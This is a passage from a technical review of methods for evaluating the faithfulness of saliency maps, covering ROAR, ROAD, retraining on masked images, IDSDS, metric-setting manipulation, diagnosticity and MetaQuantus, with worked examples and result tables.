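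SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Like SmoothGrad, they compute maps for several noisy copies of the image (15 in this experiment). SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the values at each pixel. The table shows the versions based on gradient saliency, but those based on the other two methods also beat random order by a wide margin.

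Hooker and colleagues don't know why these two methods work so well. They observe that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. Smooth maps may have an advantage in ROAR for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

### A different network

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one being explained. Suppose an evaluator applies ROAR to the earlier skin cancer network, for which a faithful map marks the ruler beside the lesion. With the ruler removed from every image, the new network can learn to use the lesion instead, so accuracy may hardly fall, which would give the faithful map a poor score.

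ROAR can also favour a map that marks too much. If a network recognises juncos by the beak alone, a faithful map marks only the beak, and a network retrained on images without the beak can use the wings instead. If a map marks the whole bird, masking removes both, which lowers accuracy further.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network, but argue that if accuracy falls, especially compared with random removal, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the image.

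That makes a good ROAR score more informative than a bad one, though the beak example shows that even a good score doesn't prove that a map is faithful. The poor results for Integrated Gradients therefore don't establish that its maps were unfaithful, because the new networks may have learned to use other evidence.

Redundant features make this worse. In the earlier car example, the network needed only one visible wheel. A retrained network may stay accurate after losing the first wheel and fail only after losing the second. Hooker and colleagues measure accuracy at several levels of masking so that a sudden drop can show when the last of a set of redundant features has been removed. This helps if the map ranks the whole set highly, but a map of a network that used only one wheel need not rank the other highly.

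### Pixels with negative saliency

The poor results may also stem from how ROAR treats negative values. It removes pixels from the highest value to the lowest, so strongly negative pixels stay until the end. Squaring the values before ranking them makes the order depend only on their magnitude. Hooker and colleagues found that doing this to a single map was enough to bring all three basic methods slightly ahead of random order. With 90% of the pixels removed, squaring improved Guided Backpropagation by about 8.4 percentage points.

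Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, explain why a pixel with negative saliency can still help to identify the correct class. Suppose a patch of feathers raises the logit for "junco" by 1 and the logit for "sparrow" by 2. If these are the only classes and the junco's logit is 1 higher without the patch, adding the patch lowers the junco's probability from 0.73 to 0.5. A saliency map that is faithful to this probability therefore gives the patch a negative value. ROAR leaves the patch in the image, where a new network can use it to recognise the bird.

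The Birdsnap results fit this explanation. The retrained networks reached 64.64% accuracy when Hooker and colleagues kept only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, and 65.02% when they kept only the lowest-ranked 10%. Accuracy was about 38% with a random 10% and 66.65% with intact images. Both ends of the ranking therefore held far more information about the class than a random sample of pixels, probably because both contain pixels to which the network responds strongly. The shape of the mask may also have helped the retrained networks.

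The simplest correction is to rank pixels by the magnitude of their saliency. In an example from Cai and colleagues with 90% of the pixels removed, this brought the retrained accuracy for Integrated Gradients to 6% below that for random removal. The correction doesn't solve the redundancy problem, so they prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and test whether a network can still classify the image from them. Hooker and colleagues had tried this reversed test and found that it hardly distinguished between the methods.

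Cai and colleagues also propose KAFT-C, a version that retrains only the classification head, the last layer of the explained network. With 10% of the training data and 10% of the training epochs, it runs 100 times faster than training a new network on the kept pixels. Because the hidden layers stay the same, the result also reflects the explained network more closely.

### How a mask can reveal the class

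Another problem with retraining is that the network can learn from the masks. Rong and colleagues give an example with two classes in which an uninformative map gets a perfect score. The map ranks pixels so that they are removed from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network can then classify every image by which end is grey. Its accuracy stays at 100% however much of the image is missing, which is the best possible result under LeRF, where accuracy should stay high.

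The leak has the opposite effect under MoRF, where accuracy should fall. In the earlier left-or-right task, the position of the hole keeps accuracy high and makes a good map look bad. Rong and colleagues separate the effects with an identity from information theory:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask and $x'$ is the image after the removed pixels have been given new values. The mutual information $I(x';C)$ is the amount of information about the class in the altered image, and it largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask. The third is the part of the mask's information about the class that can't be recovered from the altered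 image.

In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, the class carries one bit of information. If a grey fill covers the object exactly and the rest of the image is uninformative, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0, so the altered image still contains the full bit. If the fill hides the mask perfectly, the terms are 0, 1 and 1, and the altered image contains no information about the class. A metric that removes all the useful pixels should give the second result.

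The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images from the masks alone. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second, very small network identified with almost no mistakes which pixels had been replaced with the mean colour, so a retrained network can easily find the mask.

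### ROAD: filling pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues hide the mask by estimating each missing pixel from the eight pixels around it. Their method, which they call noisy linear imputation, has three steps.

1. Write an equation for every missing pixel that sets it equal to a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12, so the weights add up to 1.
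2. Insert the known pixels and solve all the equations together, because a missing pixel may have neighbours that are also missing.
3. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale of the image data, so that a network can't learn to recognise filled pixels by their exact averages.

For example, suppose two adjacent pixels in a row are missing at the border between a dark area and a lighter one. All the known pixels in the left pixel's column and further left have the value 60, and all those in the right pixel's column and further right have 120. If the missing values are $p$ and $q$, the equations are

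$$p = \frac{60+60+60+q}{6} + \frac{60+60+120+120}{12} = 60 + \frac{q}{6}$$

$$q = \frac{p+120+120+120}{6} + \frac{60+60+120+120}{12} = 90 + \frac{p}{6}$$

The solution is $p \approx 77$ and $q \approx 103$. The filled pixels form a gradual transition between the two areas, whereas a constant colour could leave a visible spot.

Rong and colleagues also tried a generative network, which hid the masks even better on CIFAR-10. But it sometimes added false features, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and worked poorly when most of the image was missing. It also needs its own training. They therefore recommend the linear method.

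After half the pixels were removed in the order given by SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, a retrained network reached 75.0% accuracy when the gaps were filled with the mean colour and 67.5% when they were filled by linear imputation. The imputed values come only from the remaining pixels and random noise, so they add no information about the class. The higher accuracy with the mean colour therefore suggests that the mask leaked information about the class.

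ROAD (Remove and Debias) combines this imputation with the network being explained, without retraining. On CIFAR-10, testing one saliency method took 33.3 seconds, 0.9% of the 3,903 seconds needed for ROAR. The text of the paper gives 0.7%, which seems to be left over from an earlier version (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating Feature Attribution*), where the times were 43 seconds and 100 minutes. The saving comes from skipping the retraining, since removal with a constant fill and no retraining took 18 seconds.

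### Do the rankings agree under ROAD?

Rong and colleagues compared eight saliency methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and each of the two combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. The table gives Spearman correlations between the resulting rankings. The Food-101 results come from the paper's appendix.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, imputation | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, imputation |
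|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| MoRF with and without retraining | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| LeRF with and without retraining | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, imputation removes much of the conflict between MoRF and LeRF. The change is clearest for SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients. When removed pixels were filled with the mean colour and the model was retrained, this method was the worst of the four based on Integrated Gradients under MoRF and the best under LeRF. With imputation, it was the best under both. Part of ordinary SmoothGrad's poor result in ROAR may therefore have come from the masks.

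The larger photographs of Food-101 are a serious exception to the improved consistency found on CIFAR-10. In the second row, which includes ROAD because it doesn't retrain, the agreement between MoRF and LeRF falls from 0.32 with the mean colour to −0.03 with imputation. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that the methods' curves are often so close on this dataset that small differences change the ranking, which may explain the drop.

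The evidence for skipping the retraining is stronger. With imputation, the rankings with and without retraining correlate at 0.81 or more on both datasets. ROAD, which imputes without retraining, correlates less well with ROAR, which retrains on images filled with the mean colour. That correlation is only 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on Food-101, so ROAD is not simply a faster way to get ROAR's ranking.

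Imputed images still differ from the network's training images, though less than images whose removed pixels are filled with the mean colour. In the same test with half the pixels removed, the original network reached 45.6% accuracy on imputed images, 22 percentage points below the retrained one. With the mean colour, the gap was 60 points.

Cai and colleagues object that many saliency methods define importance relative to a baseline, which may not match the way ROAD replaces pixels. If Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline, its map describes the difference between the image and a black one, but ROAD tests the effect of replacing pixels with neighbouring colours. A map could be right about its own baseline and still do badly on ROAD. Hiding the mask also conflicts with removing information. If a grainy map leads the evaluator to remove scattered pixels, their neighbours can restore most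 of what was there, so the score may fall very little.

### Training the explained network on masked images

Gomez and Mouchère leave the metrics unchanged and train the network to handle the kinds of masked images the metrics use. They pair each normal batch of training images with a batch of masked ones. Each image gets one of four kinds of mask, chosen at random, which imitate the masking in average drop, average drop in deletion, DAUC and IAUC. The masks are based on a rough saliency map made by averaging the network's last feature maps.

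They also test two other changes. One adds adversarial images, which contain tiny alterations designed to mislead the network. The other replaces the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, with the focal loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With $\gamma = 2$, the extra factor divides the loss by 4 if $p$ is 0.5 and by 100 if $p$ is 0.9, so training does little to make confident predictions more confident. This is meant to make the class score fall more steadily as the evaluator masks the image. Gomez and Mouchère adjust $\gamma$ during training.

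They trained ResNet-50 networks with every combination of the changes on five image datasets: birds, cars, aircraft, the bowel and human embryos. For each network, they ranked 12 saliency methods by eight metrics and computed Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well the rankings agree across images. The table shows the average change in alpha compared with normal training.

| Change in training | All 12 methods | Four CAM methods | Four backpropagation methods | Four perturbation methods |
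|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images | +0.06 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| Adversarial images | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Focal loss | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Masked images and focal loss | +0.07 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Adversarial images and focal loss | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Masked and adversarial images | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| All three | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

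These average gains are modest, and the results differ widely between metrics. On the car photographs, training with masked images and focal loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for average drop in deletion. But it lowered alpha from 0.61 to 0.50 for average drop, and from 0.53 to 0.42 for IC-NC, the version of Insertion Correlation that reveals one cell at a time. All three changes were statistically significant. An evaluator using either of the last two metrics on cars would have been better off with normal training.

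Gomez and Mouchère also estimated what share of their test images an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of finding the same best method. Training with masked images and focal loss reduced this share from 47.3% to 28.5% for the CAM methods, which include Grad-CAM. For the perturbation methods, which include RISE and Occlusion, the share rose from 70.0% to 75.6%. Alpha had risen far more for the perturbation methods than for the CAM methods, so more agreement across the whole ranking doesn't necessarily make the best method easier to identify.

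The network becomes more robust but loses some accuracy. Training with masked images and focal loss lowered accuracy on normal bird photographs from 76.6% to 73.9%, but raised it on masked ones from 44.1% to 58.1%. With all three changes, accuracy on normal bird photographs fell to 70.0%. The losses were smaller on most other datasets, and accuracy on embryos rose slightly with masked images and focal loss. Training also takes longer, because the network processes up to four batches at each step instead of one.

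The larger drawback is that the evaluator no longer scores the network in use. A hospital that wants to check the heatmaps of its existing classifier learns little from testing a more robust replacement, which may rely on different parts of the image. The hospital can avoid this problem by deploying the replacement, but then it has to accept any loss of accuracy.

A higher alpha also shows only that the rankings are more consistent across images, and a consistent ranking could still be wrong. The training masks depend on the content of each image, so the network might learn to use their shapes, as in the leak that Rong and colleagues found. Gomez and Mouchère don't test for this.

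### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid that leak by choosing the training masks at random. They fine-tune a trained network on images, half of them intact and half with one random patch set to zero, which is roughly the average colour after normalisation. The patch's position is unrelated to the class and so can't reveal it.

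They then compute the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS). For each of the $P$ patches $p_m$ of an image $x$, they delete that patch alone and record the fall in the logit $f$. They compare these falls with the total saliency $A_{p_m}$ in each patch:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_{p_m}(x_n)\big\rangle,\ \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{p_m})\big\rangle\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the Spearman correlation over the patches of one image, $x_n^{p_m}$ is image $n$ without patch $p_m$, and $N$ is the number of images. Suppose a junco photograph has four patches whose deletion lowers the logit by 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the map's totals for these patches are 5, 3, 1 and 2. The map ranks the last two patches in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.8.

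This is close to the metric of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but the fine-tuning prepares the network for the kind of image that the test uses. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 takes about seven hours, and the same network can then be used to evaluate every saliency method. Its accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92% on intact ImageNet images, and from 41.94% to 53.97% with the most damaging patch missing. Across ten networks, accuracy on intact images never fell by more than 0.67 percentage points.

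Hesse and colleagues compared 23 saliency methods and found that signed values often score better than absolute ones, the opposite of what Hooker and colleagues found with ROAR. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A patch that counts against a class can help a retrained network identify the image, but deleting that patch raises the logit, and a map must give the patch a negative value to predict that increase.

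The correlation also doesn't depend on how confident a network is, so Hesse and colleagues use IDSDS to compare networks as well as methods. Networks designed to be explainable scored much higher than standard ones.

The fine-tuned network still differs from the original, although its accuracy suggests the difference is small. IDSDS can't measure detail within a patch. Hesse and colleagues report similar rankings with 16 and 64 patches. The score also uses only single deletions, so it has the same problem with redundancy as the metric of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

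### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What the evaluator tests | Main cost | Can it score a single map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | How well new networks can classify images without the marked pixels | 25 trainings per method and dataset, plus maps for all training images | No |
| KAFT-C | How well the explained network, with a retrained last layer, can classify images from the marked pixels | About 1% of the cost of training a new network on the kept pixels | No |
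| ROAD | How the explained network responds when neighbouring colours replace the marked pixels | 33 seconds per method on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,903 for ROAR | Yes, if the evaluator records the class score instead of accuracy |
| Training on masked images (Gomez and Mouchère) | How a more robust network responds to the usual masks | One longer training, often with some loss of accuracy | Yes, for maps of the new network |
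| IDSDS | How a fine-tuned copy responds to the loss of single patches | About seven hours of fine-tuning for a ResNet-50, then one run per patch and image | Yes, for maps of the copy |

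## Testing the metrics with uninformative maps, changed settings and known answers

Retraining and imputation reduce the mismatch between masked images and the network's training data, but a metric can still rank the wrong map higher for other reasons. Researchers look for such errors by scoring maps that contain no information about the network, by changing a metric's settings to see whether the top-ranked map changes, and by building cases in which they know the better map in advance.

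### Dummy maps among real ones

Stassin et al. ranked three dummy maps alongside nine real saliency methods. The dummies were random values, a Sobel edge map, and a bright central spot that was identical for every photograph. None of them uses the network, so a faithfulness metric should rank all three near the bottom. None of the metrics did this for every network and dataset. Pixel flipping and Selectivity, a variant of pixel flipping that removes square patches, both ranked random maps well on ResNet-50. Another metric, which measures how steadily the class score rises as pixels are restored, ranked the central spot best or worst, depending on the dataset.

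A good rank for the central spot can be correct. Photographers usually put their subject in the middle, so the spot may cover what the network relied on, even though it was drawn without using the network. This does not explain why random maps also do well. A likely reason is that scattered black squares disturb ResNet-50 more than one compact patch does, as Balasubramanian and Feizi found.

Stassin et al. did not test IROF. In Rieger and Hansen's experiments it always placed random removal last, but not always the edge detector.

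### Processing cannot add information about the network

A subtler control alters a real map without using any information from the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) apply this control to ROAR, which trains new networks on masked images, and to ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels from their neighbours.

Suppose someone blurs a saliency map using only the numbers in the map. Anyone who has the original map could blur it too, so the blurred version can't contain anything about the network that the original did not. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. For saliency maps it reads

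$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

where $X$ is the image, $A$ is the original map, $\tilde A$ is the processed map, and $Z$ stands for the network together with the saliency method. The quantity $I(Z;A\mid X)$ measures how much a person who already has the image could learn from the map about which network and method produced it.

A ROAR score depends instead on how much information about the class remains in the masked image, which the inequality does not limit. Processing can therefore remove information about the network from a map while improving its ROAR score.

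### The two-feature counterexample

Song and colleagues prove that this can happen with an example small enough to check by hand. An input has two features, each set by a fair coin toss, and the label is the first feature. One possible model relies on the first feature and another on the second. The map gives a score of 2 to the feature the model relies on and 1 to the other, so it identifies the model perfectly.

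ROAR now removes the higher-valued half of the input, which is one feature. The processing step replaces both values with their sum, then subtracts a small amount, say 0.1, from the second. Since the sum is always 3, the processed map is always (3, 2.9). The accuracies below follow from the example.

| Model relies on | Original map | Accuracy after removal and retraining | Processed map | Accuracy after removal and retraining |
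|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | (2, 1) | 50% | (3, 2.9) | 50% |
| Second feature | (1, 2) | 100% | (3, 2.9) | 50% |

Lower accuracy is better in ROAR, so the processed map scores better, with an average of 50% against 75%. But this map is the same for both models, so it contains no information about which one it is supposed to explain.

The example may not represent ordinary practice. The second model relies on a coin toss unrelated to the label, so its predictions are no better than chance, and few people would deploy it. The processing step also happens to suit the data. If it subtracted 0.1 from the first value instead, ROAR would always remove the useless feature, and accuracy would be 100% for both models. The theorem establishes that uninformative processing can improve a score, but experiments are needed to find out whether it usually does.

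### Blurred maps score better

Song and colleagues tried two simple filters. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel replaces each saliency value with a weighted average of the values around it. Max-pooling replaces it with the highest value in the surrounding 3-by-3-pixel square. They compared filtered and unfiltered versions of nine kinds of map, including some uninformative baselines, on three datasets: CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of birds (CUB-200). They removed 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels, which gives 81 comparisons for each filter. The table shows how many times the filtered map did better, judged by the mean over five training runs.

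| Metric | Max-pooling | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

If filtering made no difference, the filtered map would win about half the time. But the counts record only the direction of each difference, and Song and colleagues note that individual differences can be small. The comparisons also overlap, because the same map appears at three levels of removal. The filters helped most on the bird photographs.

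A test of two random masks suggests a reason. Song and colleagues removed either randomly scattered pixels or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area from the bird photographs, then retrained the network. Neither mask depends on the network.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy with scattered pixels removed | Accuracy with one block removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
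| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

When 90% of the pixels are removed as scattered dots, the remaining pixels are still spread across the whole bird, and a retrained network can recognise the species in 62% of the photographs. Removing a single block of the same size usually hides the bird completely. ROAR would therefore rate a meaningless block as a much better explanation than meaningless dots.

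This preference is the opposite of the one that seems to help random maps in pixel flipping. Once retraining has accustomed the network to scattered holes, a compact hole does more damage because it destroys more of the picture. Imputation should have a similar effect, since it can restore scattered pixels much better than the middle of a large hole. That would explain why ROAD shares the problem.

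Song and colleagues also measured the shape of the masks by their total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. For these masks, that is the number of borders between removed and kept pixels. Four removed pixels in a square have 8 such borders, and four isolated ones have 16. Across the unfiltered maps, a linear fit on total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Maps with less total variation had better scores.

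Grad-CAM is the exception, as filtering its maps gave inconclusive results on all three datasets. Its maps come from a coarse grid and are already smooth, so a filter a few pixels wide changes them little. This fits the explanation based on blur but doesn't help to confirm it.

### Could smoothing improve a map?

A defender of ROAR could answer that blurred maps score better because blurring makes them more accurate. Suppose a network relies equally on the third, fourth and fifth of seven pixels in a row, and a noisy method gives the seven pixels the values 0, 0.4, 1.1, 0.2, 1.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The three highest values belong to the fifth, third and second pixels, so the map misses the fourth. Averaging each pixel's value with those of its immediate neighbours gives the fourth 0.87, the third 0.57, the fifth 0.53 and no other pixel more than 0.50, so the three highest values now belong to the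 pixels the network uses.

This is compatible with the data processing inequality. The smoothed map contains no more information than the noisy one, but it presents that information in a more usable ranking, much as a denoised photograph can be easier to read than the original. Conversely, reversing the ranking in every map would preserve all the information about the network but make the maps useless as explanations. A loss of information therefore doesn't prove that a map has become less faithful, which weakens the criticism of ROAR based on the theorem.

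The strong association between total variation and accuracy is also inconclusive. Methods that produce smooth maps may be better at finding the object too, and both properties would lower the accuracy of a retrained network.

The random block's score can't come from finding informative regions, yet it differs from the scattered pixels' score by 43 percentage points when half the image is removed. Shape alone can therefore change a ROAR score substantially. It remains unclear how much of the gain from blurring real maps comes from shape and how much from removing noise. Testing blurred random maps could separate the two, because blurring can't recover informative regions from a random map. If these maps improve as much as blurred gradient maps do, shape is probably the main cause.

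Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' total variation beside their ROAR or ROAD scores, so that readers can tell when the best-scoring map is simply the smoothest. They don't advise abandoning either metric. Their evidence is mostly limited to images, where neighbouring pixels carry similar information.

### What this could mean for IROF

IROF averages saliency within segments before it removes anything, so it applies its own smoothing to every map it scores and always removes coherent patches. The segmentation depends on the image and not on the network. The theorem also covers processing that uses the image, so this averaging can't add information about the network.

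Removing whole segments may reduce the bias, because neither a grainy gradient map nor a smooth Grad-CAM map then has an advantage at the scale of single pixels. The advantage could remain at a larger scale. A smooth map will tend to rank adjacent segments together, so removing them leaves one large hole, while a grainy map may scatter its top segments over the picture.

This is an inference, as Song and colleagues did not test IROF. A simple test would compare the fall in class score after removing 30 randomly chosen segments from each photograph with the fall after removing 30 adjoining segments around a random starting point. A large difference would mean that IROF also responds to the shape of the removed area. The direction of the difference is hard to predict, because IROF doesn't retrain the network, and filling gaps with a constant colour can favour scattered holes.

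### Choosing the settings to suit a method

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, keep the maps fixed and vary the metric's settings, unlike the controls so far, which vary the maps. They consider how an adversary might manipulate the evaluation by choosing settings that other researchers would accept without question.

They scored LRP, gradient saliency and Kernel SHAP by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The adversary could choose one of three region sizes, replace pixels with Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a blurred copy, and normalise the maps or not. All 18 combinations were based on common practice. On handwritten digits, changing only the pixel replacement moved LRP from last place to first.

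| Replacement | LRP | Gradient saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blur | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for the settings that most favoured each method over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three rank first.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient saliency | Kernel SHAP |
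|---|---|---|---|
| None (a common default) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Some of these margins are narrow, and a lead of 0.4 might disappear with other X-rays, but LRP's fall from first to last place is much larger. The ImageNet results, which came from only 100 photographs, were harder to manipulate. Gradient saliency stayed in first place whichever method the settings favoured, though its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.8 to under 0.5.

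The paper also reports how far an adversary can improve a single method's score, but these figures are less impressive than they look. LRP's score on digits fell from 25.20 to 7.86. Areas this far above 1 must be measured in steps of the curve instead of the share of the image removed. Doubling the region size halves the number of steps, which roughly halves the area whatever the map. A reader comparing two papers would notice this if both stated their region sizes, but might not if one left it out.

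A researcher could get such results without bad intentions, by trying a few settings and keeping the ones under which the curves "look right". Stassin et al. compared four replacements on ImageNet (black, white and two random fills) and found that the rankings of methods by pixel flipping under two different fills sometimes had a Kendall correlation below 0.2, which means they agreed on fewer than 60% of pairs of methods.

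Selectivity was the exception in that comparison, as its rankings correlated above 0.85 between all the fills. On ImageNet it removes 14×14-pixel patches, which are close in size to IROF's average segment, so IROF's rankings might be similarly stable. But Selectivity also ranked random maps well on ResNet-50, so its stability doesn't mean it ranks methods correctly.

### Ranking across all the settings

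Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank as a safeguard. The evaluator ranks the methods under every combination of settings, counting from 0 for the best, divides each rank by the number of methods, and averages the results. With three methods, the average lies between 0 and 0.67.

Over all four datasets, LRP had the best average at 0.29, followed by Kernel SHAP at 0.31 and gradient saliency at 0.41. Gradient saliency came first on three of the four datasets under the default settings, so testing only those settings would have favored the method that did worst overall.

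The published standard deviations need checking before anyone relies on these averages. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, LRP has an average of 0.33 with a standard deviation of zero, which would mean it came second under every combination. But the paper's other results put it last under two of the combinations the search selected.

Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that computing every combination takes many times more computation, that the ranks depend on which methods are compared, and that someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. An adversary could manipulate the results through that decision. Averaging also can't correct a fault that most of the settings share. If all the replacements produce unnatural images, a method that benefits from unnatural images will have a good average rank.

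A small version of the procedure would be practical for IROF. Two numbers of segments and two fill colours make four combinations, and a method that leads in all four has much stronger support than one that leads with 300 segments and the mean colour. Rieger and Hansen's results with black fill are a good reason to vary the colour.

### Diagnosticity: does a metric beat random explanations?

Stable rankings can still be wrong, so the remaining tests supply part of the right answer. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as

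$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

This is the probability that the metric ranks explanation $u$ above explanation $v$, given that $u$ is more faithful. Random guessing would give 50%.

Pairs in which $u$ is known to be more faithful are hard to find. Chan and colleagues work with text classifiers, whose explanations give each word an importance score. They take $u$ from a real method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and fill $v$ with random numbers. They can't guarantee that $u$ is more faithful in every pair, but they prove that if it is more faithful with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$. For instance, if $u$ is more faithful in at least 95% of pairs, the error is at most five percentage points.

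They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. Two of the datasets contain film reviews and the third contains news. The classifiers were BERT, a widely used language model, and a small convolutional network. The table gives the average diagnosticity over the three datasets.

| Metric | What it measures | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Average fall in probability when the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words are missing | 76.7% | 75.5% |
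| Sufficiency | Average fall when only those words remain | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | Correlation of importance with the probability as words return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | Correlation of importance with the effect of removing each word alone | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of words to remove before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
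| Most informative token | Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Comprehensiveness is close to AOPC with the most relevant features removed first. It does best on average for both classifiers, but a random explanation still scored at least as well as a real one in about a quarter of the pairs. The last metric's 8% makes it look worse than it is. Removing one word seldom changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually score zero, and the definition counts a tie as a failure.

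The choice of real methods gives the Correlation metric an advantage. Word Omission, one of the six sources of $u$, defines a word's importance as the fall in probability when that word is removed. Correlation's formula compares importance with these same falls, so Word Omission always gets a perfect score and almost always beats the random explanation. If Word Omission supplied a sixth of the pairs, Correlation's diagnosticity on the other five sources was only about 60% for BERT.

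The test also depends on the assumption that real methods beat random numbers. Researchers dispute this for images, since ROAR ranked three common methods below a random order. Random numbers are also a weak baseline, because a metric that merely gave higher scores to smooth maps, or to maps that mark edges, could reach a high diagnosticity on photographs.

The numbers also don't carry over to images, because an evaluator can remove a word from a review without replacing it but has to fill removed pixels with some other value.

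The nearest equivalent for IROF is Rieger and Hansen's paired test, which compared removing the segments a map ranks highest with removing random ones. Their t-statistics can be converted into rough diagnosticities. Dividing t by the square root of the number of images gives the average difference in standard deviations, and if the differences are normally distributed, this determines how often the map beats random removal.

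| What the evaluator removed | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Segments, mean colour | about 81% | about 87% |
| Segments, black | about 60% | about 75% |
| Pixels, mean colour | about 63% | about 68% |

IROF's segments do well by this measure when they are replaced with the mean colour. For gradient saliency, segments replaced with black do no better than single pixels replaced with the mean colour. These estimates have the same limits as the t-tests they come from.

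### MetaQuantus: known disturbances

MetaQuantus, the procedure by Hedström and colleagues that gave IROF a middling score on satellite images, tests metrics using disturbances of known severity, without assuming that any saliency method is better than another. A minor disturbance, such as noise of at most 0.001 added to each pixel, leaves the predicted class unchanged, while a disruptive one changes it. The evaluator can also disturb the network by multiplying its weights by random numbers, which are close to 1 for a minor disturbance and far from 1 for a disruptive one.

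A metric's result is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1. Two of them use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the scores before and after a disturbance differ systematically. The table gives the ImageNet results for two metrics, averaged over disturbances of the image and of the network. The second column gives the result calculated for a metric that returns random numbers when ranking three saliency methods, as in this experiment. Faithfulness Correlation replaces random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total saliency with the fall in class score.

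| Part | Random numbers | Faithfulness Correlation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores stay similar after a minor disturbance | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Scores change after a disruptive one | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Each method keeps its rank after a minor one | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The score gets worse after a disruptive one | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

On this test, Faithfulness Correlation is barely distinguishable from random numbers. Pixel flipping is clearly better, although imperceptible noise still changed the rank it gave a method in almost three out of ten cases. IROF's 0.60 on satellite images lies between the two. This comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but IROF's scores were not just random.

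The first part doesn't separate the metrics because, when nothing has changed systematically, the p-values of the Wilcoxon test are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A well-behaved metric will therefore usually score about 0.5 on this part, which limits its overall score to about 0.88.

The parts of MetaQuantus about disruption are questionable because they would mark down a faithfulness metric for giving a high score to a scrambled network's saliency map, even though that score might be right. Scrambling a network's weights makes its predictions useless, but a good saliency method should explain the scrambled network as faithfully as the original.

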